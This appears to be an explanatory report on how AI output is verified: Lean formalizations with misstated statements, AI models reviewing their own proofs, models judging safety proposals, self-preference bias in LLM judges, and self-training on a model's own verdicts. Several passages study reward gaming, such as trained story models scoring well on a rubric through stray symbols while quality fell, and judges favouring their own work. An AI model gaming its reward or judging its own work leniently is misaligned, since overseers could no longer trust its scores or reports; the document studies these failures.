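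A perfect kernel would still only show that the proof establishes the theorem as written. A lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, uses the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd. In Lean, this is:

```lean
∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → 2 < p → Odd p
```

In words, for every natural number p, if p is prime and 2 is less than p, then p is odd. Now suppose a model reverses the inequality:

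```lean
∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → p < 2 → Odd p
```

No prime is less than 2, so this statement is vacuous, meaning that it makes no claim about any number. Lean will accept a proof of it, and would also accept one if the statement ended in `Even p`.

A mistake in a definition is harder to notice, because the theorem itself can look right:

```lean
def IsOdd (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + 1

∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → 2 < p → IsOdd p
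```

An odd number has the form 2k + 1, but this definition omits the 2, so every number except zero counts as odd. Lean will accept a proof of the theorem, which now means only that primes greater than 2 are not zero. As with a software test that has the wrong expected result, the check runs properly but uses the wrong standard.

### Which statements have to match

A long Lean proof contains many intermediate theorems, and a model can misstate some of them without making the final result false. According to Anthropic, people wrote only the one-line goal for its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, while a team of Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them over eleven days. If an agent misstates an intermediate theorem, the team may be unable to prove it or use it in the next step. The mistake can't make Lean accept a false goal, so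 only the goal and the definitions it depends on have to be right.

For Fermat's theorem, a program could check the goal too. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a comparison program confirmed that this statement matched the goal.

To verify a printed proof as well as its conclusion, a Lean proof has to match the printed argument as well as the theorem's statement. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the printed one. A theorem can be true even if its printed proof contains a mistake, so a Lean proof that uses a different argument supports the theorem but does not show that the printed proof is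 correct. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) proposes measuring a formalization against the paper it formalizes, by recording which of that paper's definitions, lemmas and theorems have Lean versions.

### How the laboratories checked their statements

A formal version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis needs more definitions than Fermat's theorem does. It has to specify a machine, what counts as one step, and how the machine reads a 3-SAT formula. If the definition allowed the machine to do unlimited work in one step, a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would be easy to find, but it would not refute the original hypothesis.

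Claims about running time are also awkward to prove in Lean. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a classic proof. Claude could formalize its main argument, which is about probabilities, without much trouble. The proof also requires that a computer can quickly compare some strings of bits and combine the results. Fortnow had thought this too obvious to mention, but it is very complicated to prove for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

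Anthropic left it to AI models to compare the Lean proof with the printed proof. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company's paper, according to which AI models wrote the Lean proof and "other instances of the same models" reviewed it. Anthropic kept the file containing the formal statement short so that people could read it, but acknowledged that no machine had checked the statement against the paper. At the time, the company knew of no person who had checked it either.

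This is self-verification, but the models have much less to check than if they were grading the whole proof. Lean would have rejected any mistaken step in the reasoning. But if the models had misread the hypothesis, the reviewing models might have misread it in the same way, much as Aletheia's verifier passed answers based on misreadings of Erdős problems.

OpenAI's formal theorem differed from its printed one. The exponent in the Lean version has an extra factor of log log n:

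n · (log log n)² / √log n.

With logarithms to base 2 and the constant multiple ignored, the exponent is about 0.02n in the paper and 0.39n in Lean when log n is 2^20, or about a million. When log n is 2^40, the exponents are about 0.00004n and 0.0015n. Both coefficients of n shrink towards zero as n grows, so the weaker Lean theorem still refutes the hypothesis. OpenAI disclosed the difference in the document that describes what its Lean proof covers, but did not name anyone who had compared the formal statement with the paper.

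### What outsiders checked

Outsiders began reading the formal statements almost immediately. On 27 October Szeider reported that OpenAI's statement correctly expressed the intended result, with the weaker running time. Totó Busnello read both companies' statements by hand but, as Novaknown notes, did not compare them with the papers.

Carlos Toledo found a gap between the formal and printed versions. Both Lean proofs count steps on an abstract machine, while the papers give running times for a model of an ordinary computer, and only an informal argument connected the two. This gap was unlikely to threaten the refutation, because standard models of computation can simulate one another while raising the running time to at most a fixed power k. Raising 2^(cn) to the power k gives 2^(kcn), and if c can be made as small as one likes, so can kc.

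On 6 November Toledo reported Lean checks that connected the two models for both companies' results. Claude agents had written the connecting proofs, and another agent had approved the library work. Lean checked the steps, so the agents' judgement again mattered mainly in deciding what the statements meant. According to Toledo's records, some connecting steps were still in prose, and the checks used modified copies of the companies' files. A reader still had to decide whether the Lean definition of the hypothesis matched the textbook definition.

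This question doesn't arise for other proofs of the refutation, because people can read them without Lean. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each wrote a simpler version within days. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and approaches and work out proof sketches.

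### How much is left to read

In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured how much reading remains after Lean checks a proof, using the ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs on 1 August 2026. According to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), an internal model produced the arguments, people prepared the papers with its help, and the model then translated the results into Lean.

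OpenAI put the theorem statements in separate files from the proofs. The proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, so the part that an expert needs to read is 379 times smaller. The statement files range from 1,117 bytes, for a question in group theory, to 10,839 bytes, for the closest vector problem, which underlies some modern cryptography.

The files are harder to check than their size suggests, because they contain 218 custom definitions for 38 theorem statements, nearly six for each. They import Mathlib but write their own definitions of the central notions. The file on the closest vector problem has 40 custom definitions, including its own Turing machines and its own version of NP. Many people have read and used Mathlib's definitions, but a reader of these files has to compare each new definition with the term's usual meaning. OpenAI's records list the work as "agent-reviewed".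 Kallel and El Louadi accept that a person may have read the statements without the records showing it.

Even careful people make mistakes in formal statements. Kallel and El Louadi cite Flyspeck, the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack equal balls. One of its statements limited the density of a packing within a sphere of radius r to π/√18 + c/r. The intended claim needs a single constant c for all packings, but the statement allowed a different c for each. The versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant", and the proof of the weaker version passes the checker.

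One of the ten results, a disputed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, shows what Lean can and can't check. The conjecture concerns groups and certain algebras built from them, and a critic objected that OpenAI's groups lack a property it requires. Kallel and El Louadi think reading the statement alone can't resolve this, but they report that the formal statement includes the property and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean has already checked that the groups have it, and the objection fails unless the kernel has a bug. The remaining doubt is about the other definitions. One of them considers only spaces at the same level as the group in Lean's hierarchy of sizes, and an expert has to decide whether that restriction matters.

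Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can ever take over this reading. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a program needs a formal version of the question, and someone then has to check that version. The argument is sound, but people don't have to redo all of the reading for every theorem. Once they agree on a definition in Mathlib, a program can check that later theorems use it, as happened with Fermat's theorem.

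The argument also doesn't show that the reader has to be human. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, beyond any algorithm. Like other results about the hardest cases, this doesn't determine how often a model misreads an ordinary theorem. They do give several examples of mistranslations by AI, but some projects have had better results:

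- In *M2F* (2026), a human expert compared model-written Lean statements from textbooks and papers with the originals, and none of them needed changing. The project still relied on the expert for the final decision, because a model that reviews statements can share the blind spots of the model that wrote them.
- In *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026), AI agents wrote all the Lean code, and several different models reviewed the main results. When they found a statement that claimed too much, it led to a correction or a narrower claim.

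Neither project measured how many faulty statements its reviewing models would miss. To estimate roughly how much the smaller task could help, suppose a model misses one serious mistake per megabyte when it checks its own work. If it had to check all the proofs of the ten results, it would miss about 21 mistakes. If Lean checked the proofs and the model checked only the statements, it would have about a one in 20 chance of missing a mistake. The true risk is probably higher, because definitions pack more meaning into each line than proofs do, and one wrong definition can change what every theorem in a file means.

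## Judging research proposals and prose

No program can score a research proposal or a short story. A model judging one has no code to run or proof to check, and experts often disagree about which work is good. One plan for making AI safe depends on such judgements.

### The case for delegating alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led this work at OpenAI, proposed building AI systems to do the research while people evaluate the results. Leike argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, with examples from computer science, games, consumer products, ordinary jobs and academic research. A referee can review a paper in hours even if the research took months.

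The plan needs more than that general claim:

1. Judging alignment research has to be easier than doing it.
2. The judges have to be good enough to reject bad work, including work that looks good.
3. Where people can't judge unaided, AI assistants have to help them without sharing the blind spots of the AI that did the research.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. People who find it obvious that checking is easier are usually thinking of problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. For other problems, checking is harder. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts.

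The example refutes a universal claim, but Leike's argument only requires the claim to hold for research. The generator could also make the check easy by supplying a proof that its program halts, much as a model supplies a Lean proof, but research proposals have no equivalent to such a proof.

Wentworth's example of portable air conditioners is closer to the problem. A single-hose unit blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm air from outside into the rest of the home. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and rate it highly because they don't know to look for the flaw. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a similar case, in which GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom design. The picture came from an image generator, and a judge would have to open the 3D file to see that the model GPT-5.5 had built was malformed.

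Leike and Wentworth therefore disagree mainly about how often bad research has flaws that its judges would miss. That is a question for experiments.

### How well experts agree about proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. One question was what research would help when a company's security tests show high scores but new kinds of attack still get through.

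Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four reviewers, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% among judgements that researchers made with strong confidence.

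To get a usable benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs. Scores from other researchers, who hadn't discussed the proposals with the first researcher, matched the first researcher's preference 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

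The 77% figure therefore applies to unusually clear cases. The low agreement on ordinary pairs counts against Leike's first premise, at least for quick judgements of proposals. A finished study may be easier to judge because it has results.

Transcripts of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which more careful reading would fix. In 23%, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and rereading the proposal can't settle those. In 21%, they put different weight on importance, novelty and ease.

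### How well models match the experts

Baig and colleagues gave the same pairs to 19 models at their highest reasoning effort. Claude Fable 5 did best, matching 60% of the expert labels. The other 18 scored within the range expected from guessing, roughly 40% to 60% with so few pairs. Even Fable 5's score is weak evidence of skill, because if 19 models guessed independently, the best would reach 60% about half the time. The effect of effort is better evidence. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest, and the gain from effort was as large when it scored proposals one at a time.

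Some of the failure can be traced to the models judging proposals by how well they answered their questions. Both the researchers and the models were instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% describe the same runs, it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which suggests a consistent mistake. On these 18 pairs, 42% of the models' explanations relied on the question, compared with 5% on the others. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points.

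Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Examples of the researchers' past preferences helped some models and hurt others. The models often derived crude rules from these examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

The way Baig and colleagues produced the proposals may have made the task harder for models. Opus 4.6 wrote several candidates at each stage and helped select the best, so the differences that remained may be ones that models are poor at detecting. A random sample of drafts might have given them easier choices.

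A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side in *TASTE* had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule allowed each researcher about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and according to the commenter, Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More effort might raise both the 60% and the 77%, so the gap between them is weak evidence of what either side could do with a day to investigate.

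Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues report that both performed near chance on TASTE. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten points, so the benchmark provides little evidence about which models judge proposals better.

### What counts as a good proposal

TASTE measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. A model could therefore disagree with the experts and be right. This is more plausible for ordinary pairs of proposals, where agreement among the experts was low, than for the clear cases in the benchmark.

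Other researchers have looked for a standard outside the judges' opinions. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* used how quickly papers gather citations, which 2025 models predicted poorly. Citations also reflect fashion and the fame of a laboratory, so a poor prediction doesn't prove poor judgement. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from conference submissions and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. These labels are still opinions, although the reviewers had read the finished papers.

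*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared model-written proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The models saw only literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. The proposals matched the broad directions of the work published in 2026 but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison tests how well models generate proposals, and it penalises good ideas that nobody pursued.

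### When an experiment can settle the question

Models can do much better when they can try an idea and measure the result. An agent that can do this doesn't need good judgement about proposals, because a bad idea gets a poor test score and wastes only one experiment. The score serves as the verifier, so the remaining risk is that a method improves the score without fixing the underlying failure.

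Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models choose experiments. A model designed experiments on a fixed machine-learning problem, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model read the results and chose what to try next. Every model used the same coding agent, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison. Across eight tasks, the best human attempt used an estimated 2.3 times as much computation for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

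TASTE and TasteVal tested different models on different tasks, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of seeing results. Seeing results is still a plausible explanation, because about a quarter of the experts' disagreements in TASTE were over the kind of facts that experiments can reveal, and TasteVal gave its models that information as they worked.

TasteVal's tasks represent AI development in general, not safety research. If the result carries over to safety research, Leike's plan looks promising where people can already measure the failure they want to fix. Baig and colleagues point out that much safety research lacks such a measure. Some of it forecasts the risks of systems that don't exist yet, and work on detecting deception depends on knowing what a model believes and intends. People would have to judge such work by reading it, which is the situation Wentworth worries about.

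### Preferring one's own work

A judge also has to be fair when one of the works is its own. TASTE hardly tested this, because Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every pair. But a system needs this fairness when it chooses between its own draft and a person's.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models scored 65% on average against the standard the group expects of human work. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models had met the employee standard. On tasks like these, a model that favoured its own draft over an employee's would often choose the worse one.

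In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models favour their own work in a simpler task, comparing summaries of news articles. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own summaries from those by other models or people more often than chance. Training models to recognise their own writing better also increased their preference for it proportionally. The researchers took this as evidence that recognition contributes to the bias, although the training might have changed the preference in some other way.

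Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed a different cause in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). A language model assigns a higher probability to its own writing than to most other text. The researchers found that models rated high-probability text more highly than people did, whether or not the model had written it. On this account, a model can favour its own work without recognising it, and will also favour another model's text if the style is familiar. That would fit the leniency Lu and colleagues found towards solutions that resemble the verifier's own.

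A model's preference for its own work is a bias only if that work isn't better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used mathematics, factual and programming questions with known answers to distinguish bias from justified preference. Strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right. But when their own answers were wrong, strong models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer them anyway. Models did this less when they reasoned at length before judging.

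Without an answer key, the only way to tell a deserved preference from a biased one is to trust another judge. Self-preference matters less when a model chooses among its own drafts, because the style is familiar in all of them and so gives none a large advantage.

### Choosing among drafts of a story

The best evidence that a model can judge its own open-ended work comes from fiction writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* had two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, write several stories for the same prompt. Each model then compared every pair of its own stories, and the researchers kept the one that won most often. GPT-5.2 judged that story against five others the researchers had held back.

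The chosen stories won more than half of these comparisons even when the model chose between only two drafts. They won more often as the number of drafts grew, and the larger model gained more. No person judged this step, so the result shows that the small models' choices agreed with GPT-5.2's.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* also derives what such a choice is worth. Suppose a judge picks between two drafts that differ in quality by D, and picks the better one with probability q. Compared with taking a draft at random, the average gain is

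gain = average of D × (q − ½).

Suppose two drafts differ by 20 points on average, and a judge picks the better one 65% of the time however large the difference. Using the judge's pick instead of a random one then adds three points on average, while a perfect judge would add ten. There is no gain if the drafts are equally good or the judge is guessing, and there is a loss if the judge tends to pick the worse draft.

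The formula shows roughly what the scores on TASTE mean. If the expert labels were true measures of quality, a judge that was right 60% of the time would capture a fifth of the possible gain from choosing between two proposals, and one right 77% of the time would capture just over half. A judge below 50% would do worse than picking at random.

### Training on the rankings

The researchers then used the rankings as a reward for training Qwen3-4B. For each prompt, the model wrote eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them. A story's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat.

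A fixed set of criteria didn't work well as a reward. When the judge scored each story against a whole rubric at once, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but outside comparisons showed no consistent improvement. Some stories contained stray symbols or foreign words that the judge hadn't penalised. Even when models trained on a single sensible criterion, they kept getting better at it while the overall quality of their stories peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

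The method therefore changes the target before this happens. The judge starts with one criterion, whether the story fits the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps until it has 13. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. Three random orders worked about as well as the planned one or better, so the benefit seems to come from changing the target rather than from the order of the criteria.

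The table gives results on Creative Writing V3, a public benchmark, according to three model judges. The first column of figures is for the fixed rubric. The rubric scores, out of 100, come from the same judges marking stories individually.

| Judge | Wins against original model, fixed rubric | Wins against original model, changing criteria | Rubric score, original model | Rubric score, changing criteria |
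|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61.1% | 69.3% | 45.4 | 50.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.7% | 59.2% | 40.8 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.9% | 65.4% | 51.2 | 58.1 |

People mostly agreed that the stories had improved. Three professional annotators each made 500 comparisons. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. If they always had to pick one of the two stories, pairs of annotators agreed about 81% of the time on average, far more than the 53% among safety researchers before discussion. The stories came from two different models, though, and may have differed more obviously than the proposals did.

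Judgements that originated in a 4-billion-parameter model therefore led to writing that people preferred. This is evidence for Leike's general claim from a field where quality can't be checked exactly. The trained model also won 40.0% of comparisons with the untrained Qwen3-8B, up from 12.1%, so some of the improvement would otherwise have required a larger model.

The model judged whether one story had more natural dialogue or a better-earned ending than another, but the researchers supplied the 13 criteria, so people still decided what mattered. Training on HealthBench, a set of conversations about health, raised the score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric, but the researchers again supplied criteria, drawing some of them from the benchmark's own marking guides.

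Comparing answers in pairs mattered much less on HealthBench than in fiction. Changing criteria gave a 13.4% gain there even with ordinary scores, whereas on a second fiction benchmark, replacing pairwise comparisons with ordinary scores lowered the win rate by 18 points. A judge can directly check whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, but it has no fixed scale for how well a plot develops.

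### How much a model's score can settle

The trained model had learned to write stories that a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B favored, so its stories might merely have exploited that copy's weaknesses. Using GPT-5.2, Claude and DeepSeek as judges guards against this, because such stories should not have scored well with three unrelated models. But the judges disagreed about the size of the improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of comparisons but gave them slightly lower scores on average than the original model's, so a paper could report success or failure depending on which of these two results it included.

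Agreement between model judges is also weaker evidence if they all favour fluent, predictable prose, and adding a fourth model with the same preference wouldn't reveal it. The fiction result is convincing because of the human comparisons. They also give some reason to trust GPT-5.2's judgments of similar stories, since the win rate from its judgments was within about a point of the human one.

Models compared badly with people at judging safety proposals. If a laboratory trained a model to write proposals and another model rated them as improved, TASTE gives little reason to expect that experienced researchers would agree. Because the researchers also disagree with one another, even their approval would be only modest evidence that a proposal was good until someone ran the experiments.

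## Training on a model's own verdicts without an answer key

The training methods described so far all drew on people or an answer key at some point. For example, DeepSeekMath-V2 began with proofs that mathematicians graded, and the model that learned from rankings of its own stories used criteria that researchers wrote. In the strictest closed loop, a model gets questions without answers, judges its own attempts, and trains on those judgements. Some models have improved a great deal this way, while others improved at first but ended up giving the same answer to every question.

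### Can a closed loop add anything?

Information theory seems to rule out any benefit. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of the field, states that processing data can't add information about its source. Let W stand for the facts about the world, M for the model, and T for anything computed from M alone. Then

I(W; T) ≤ I(W; M),

where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A model retrained on its own verdicts is such a T, apart from anything it picks up from the wording of the questions. If its original training data contained nothing about the score of some basketball game, it can't learn the score by judging its own guesses.

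The theorem limits how much information a model holds, but accuracy also depends on how easily the model can use it. A large number determines its prime factors, yet finding them may take a long calculation, and writing them down is useful even though it adds no information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model may likewise hold "hidden knowledge" that is hard to get at, and that self-training can turn it into answers the model gives at the first attempt. The models that recognised Davidson and colleagues' invented facts before they could recall them had knowledge of this kind.

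### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues describe self-training as sharpening, which trains a new model to give the response with the highest self-reward. A self-reward is any score for a response that comes from the original model alone, such as its verdict on the response or its confidence in it.

Their theory uses the simplest self-reward, log π(y | x), which is highest for the response that the original model is most likely to give. Call that response y*(x). A new model π̂ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

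π̂(y*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ for at least a share 1 − ε of questions.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the new model gives the original model's most likely response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of questions. The definition does not require that response to be correct. Sharpening raises accuracy only if the model's most likely responses are better than its average ones.

A model needs training to give its own most likely response because it writes one token at a time, and the most likely first token doesn't always begin the most likely response. Suppose a model begins with A 60% of the time and with B 40%. After A, it splits evenly between two endings, so each of those responses has a probability of 30%. After B, it always continues the same way, so that response has a probability of 40%. Picking the most likely token at each step leads to A and misses the most likely response. In the worst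 case, finding that response is NP-hard, while calculating the probability of a given response is easy. Once training has pushed the most likely response above 50%, picking the most likely token at each step will always find it.

Training by sampling can also reinforce a response only after the model has produced it. A response with a probability of one in 1,000 takes an average of 1,000 draws to appear. Huang, Block and colleagues define a coverage coefficient, the average of 1/π(y*(x) | x) over questions, and prove that in the worst case the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to it. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid this requirement, but only when the family of models has additional structure.

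In the experiments, seven models each generated 50 responses to every question in six tasks, and the most probable response was kept. This was more accurate than a single random response in every case. On every task, it was also more accurate than picking the most probable token at each step for at least one model. Generating more responses sometimes lowered accuracy, either because a weak model's probabilities didn't reliably indicate which response was correct or because the most probable response was a short one that left out the reasoning.

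They then trained two small models on the most likely responses. Compared with picking the most likely token at each step before training, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% in relative terms on MATH, 12% on a set of logic questions and 2% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B gained 9% on MATH, though with a wide margin of error. These results come from the best saved version in each training run, so if that version was chosen by its accuracy, the results still depended on an answer key.

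### How a majority vote moves two questions in opposite directions

Many closed loops use majority voting as the self-reward, rewarding every response that reaches the most common final answer. The vote adds up the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that reach the same answer.

Suppose a model answers question A correctly 40% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, and spreads the remaining 25% over many other answers. On question B, it is right 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. If each round of training doubles the weight of the most common answer relative to all the others, the shares change as follows:

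| Round | A: right answer | A: common wrong answer | B: right answer | B: common wrong answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 21% | 57% | 39% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 14% | 73% | 43% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 8% | 84% | 46% |

Average accuracy rises towards 50% as the model becomes certain of the right answer to A and of the wrong answer to B. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that rewarding the most likely answer drives its probability to 100%, whether or not it is correct.

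Training raises accuracy on the first attempt but lowers pass@8. Before training, eight attempts would include a right answer to A 98% of the time and to B 94% of the time, so pass@8 averages 96%. By the end of training, the model never answers B correctly, however many attempts it makes, and pass@8 falls to 50%.

Real votes are also noisy. Question A is close enough that, with 64 responses, the common wrong answer would win the vote about 30% of the time by chance.

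### What happens over repeated rounds

In the example, a majority vote over the model's answers is right on one of the two questions throughout. Its advantage over a single answer falls from 15 points to four after three rounds, because more of the model's answers now match the vote. Song and colleagues measured a similar decline when Qwen-1.5 models judged their own answers to GSM8K problems. Each model wrote its reasons, gave a yes-or-no verdict, and trained on the answers it had accepted.

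The generator-verifier gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Although the relative gap grows with training computation, it shrank at about the same rate in models of different sizes. When the 7-billion-parameter model scored its answers by the probability of the word "Correct", without writing reasons, the gap was nearly gone after one round.

Accuracy after the first round can overstate how much the verdicts helped. The 7B and 14B models improved more than their gaps predicted, and the researchers traced the extra improvement to formatting. GSM8K's grader requires the final answer in a set form, and training taught the models to use it, so the grader began accepting correct answers it had previously rejected.

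As the example suggests, pass@k rose with each round for small k and fell for large k, up to 128 attempts. When Song and colleagues used true labels to filter the 7B model's answers, pass@k no longer fell. It still fell when a 72B model judged the answers, because the larger model also accepted some wrong answers and training concentrated on them. The decline therefore comes from errors in the verdicts, which a better verifier reduces but does not eliminate.

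### Knights and knaves

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between a model's own verdicts and an answer key. It uses puzzles about people who are either knights, who always tell the truth, or knaves, who always lie. For example, if Ann says Bob is a knave and Bob says they are both knights, Ann must be a knight and Bob a knave. Each extra person doubles the number of possible combinations, and a program can generate puzzles with exactly one solution.

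The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and then, under a second prompt, judged each solution 16 times. With a voting threshold of 0.6, a solution counted as right if at least ten of the 16 verdicts accepted it, and as wrong if at least ten rejected it. The researchers discarded solutions with a more even split. They then paired accepted solutions with rejected ones and trained the model to make the accepted solution more likely relative to the rejected one.

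A higher threshold makes the labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, scored 31.0% before training. After training, it scored 38.4% with a simple majority, 40.7% with a threshold of 0.6 and 39.7% with a threshold of 0.8.

Qi and colleagues compared four kinds of closed loop. The first was a single round of judging and training. In the second, the model criticised and revised its solutions for up to four rounds, and a rejected draft and its accepted revision made a pair. The third repeated the first loop three times on the same puzzles. These three loops used only puzzles with two or three people, while the fourth trained the model on puzzles of that size first and then on puzzles with four or five people.

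| Gemma 3 4B | Source of labels | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| One round | Own verdicts | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| One round with revision | Own verdicts | 75.8% | 46.4% | 17.1% | 42.2% |
| Three rounds | Own verdicts | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Small puzzles, then larger | Own verdicts | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
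| One round | Answer key | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| Small puzzles, then larger | Answer key | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

The researchers compare all four closed loops with a score of 53.3%, and the loops fall 8 to 13 points short. That score took two stages of training with an answer key, so the comparison is fair only for the loop that also had two stages. When the number of stages is the same, training on the model's own verdicts produced about 62% of the gain from training with an answer key (9.7 of 15.6 points in one round, and 13.8 of 22.3 points in two stages).

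Even these results slightly overstate what the closed loops achieved, because the researchers tried several thresholds and the table shows only the best result for each loop. Choosing the best threshold requires knowing the right answers. In the third round, only one of the four thresholds improved on the second round's 43.3%, and the worst brought the model back to 40.4%.

The order of the two kinds of label made a large difference. A model that trained first on its own verdicts and then on the answer key also reached 53.3%, so using the answer key in the first stage had added nothing. The reverse order reached 48.0% at best. The model's own verdicts were good enough for initial training on small puzzles, but they couldn't replace the answer key on larger ones.

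### Weak verdicts and larger models

The 4B model learned from surprisingly weak verdicts. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, it accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones, so acceptance raised the odds that a solution was right by about 24%. After one round of training, it accepted 31 right solutions and 9 wrong ones, so acceptance more than tripled the odds. The sample is small, but it suggests that training the model on its own verdicts also made it better at judging solutions.

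Before training, the 1B model could not usefully tell right solutions from wrong ones. It accepted 16 of 50 right solutions and 15 of 50 wrong ones, and training on its verdicts hardly changed its accuracy. The next table compares different models after one round.

| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts with revision | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
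| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

When the 12B model revised its solutions, it scored within a point of what training on the answer key achieved, a difference small enough to be chance. Qi and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models can make better use of their own feedback. However, the comparison is with only one round of training on an answer key, and a second stage took the 4B model almost seven points higher. The result also may not carry over to other model families, since the Qwen model is larger than Gemma 3 4B but gained only about two of the 13 points available.

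When the 4B model revised a sample of 100 solutions once, it fixed 27 of the 41 wrong ones and made 12 of the 59 right ones wrong. The 1B model fixed about as many solutions as it made wrong, so it could learn little from its revised drafts.

### Harder puzzles and ordinary mathematics

Training on small puzzles helped with larger ones. The best closed loop raised the 4B model's accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people from 10.3% to 20.6%. Training with an answer key raised it to 28.2%.

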